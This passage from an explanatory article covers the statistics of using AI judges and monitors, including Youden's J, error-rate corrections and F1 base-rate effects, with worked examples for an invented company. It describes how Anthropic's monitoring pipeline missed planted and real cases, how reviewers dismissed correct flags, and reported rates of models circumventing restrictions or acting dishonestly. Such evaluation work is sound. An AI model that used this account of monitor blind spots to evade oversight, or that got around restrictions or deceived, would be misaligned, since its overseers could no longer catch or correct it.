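Reusing old error rates is especially risky when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A comparison on these questions that used the same correction for both models ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence.

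The same could happen to the invented company if an update halved its failure rate to 0.5% but the new model's style raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. The judge would then mark 3.4% of replies as failures. The old correction would turn this into an estimated failure rate of 1.6%, and the company would conclude that the update had made things worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

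### How Anthropic checks its monitors

Companies that use AI judges on real traffic usually have less evidence about the judges than these formulas require. Anthropic described its system in its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. AI monitors read much of the work that staff do with AI agents and flag suspicious actions. A second stage filters the flags, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

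To test the second stage, Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the system brought four of them to researchers' attention. With so few transcripts, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. The company also tested the monitors on larger collections of transcripts, many of them synthetic. In one comparison, the monitor caught all of the synthetic dangerous transcripts but missed some of the few real ones, which fits the suspicion that planted failures are easier to find.

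Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check other AI graders used in training and in behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the AI's scores, and found few important misses. This is the right kind of check for misses, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were chosen at random, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the misses.

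Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model gives rates from the monitoring system. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. These figures are "according to our automated offline pipeline", so they count only what the system detected. People reading a random sample could hardly check them, because the detectable rate for 500 readings is about 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the smaller figure.

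Human reviewers can also wrongly overrule an automated judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check its training environments for flaws. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a reviewer who has seen many false alarms in a row could easily dismiss a real one. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

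A judge's score on a test set can be misleading too. Sheahan tested OpenAI's judges on a mixture of real traffic and deliberate attempts to cause misbehaviour, so problem cases were more common than in normal use. More capable models scored higher on F1, an average of sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is a fair way to rank judges, but it depends heavily on how common failures are. The invented company's judge would score 0.94 on a set in which half the replies were failures, and 0.46 on the company's real log.

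### Failures outside the judge's instructions

Many judges, unlike Sheahan's, are given a list of failures to look for, and their instructions limit what they find. Anthropic reports two incidents in which its model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on to researchers, probably because it focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them.

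Suppose the invented company instructs its judge to look only for unauthorised refund promises. The judge catches 540 of the 600 refund promises and none of the 400 wrong deadlines. If the reviewers who check the judge also look only for refund promises, they will estimate its sensitivity at 90%, and the corrected failure rate will be 0.6%. The calculations will be correct, but the rate will omit the wrong deadlines because nobody looked for them.

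If the reviewers are allowed to record any failure, the corrected rate will average 1%. The judge's sensitivity to failures of all kinds is only 54%, so the judge helps much less than the company expected. With 150 readings of replies the judge marked and 350 of replies it passed, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.20.

Reviewers also have a 76% chance of reading at least one wrong deadline in the 350 passed replies, compared with 87% if they read 500 replies drawn by simple random sampling.
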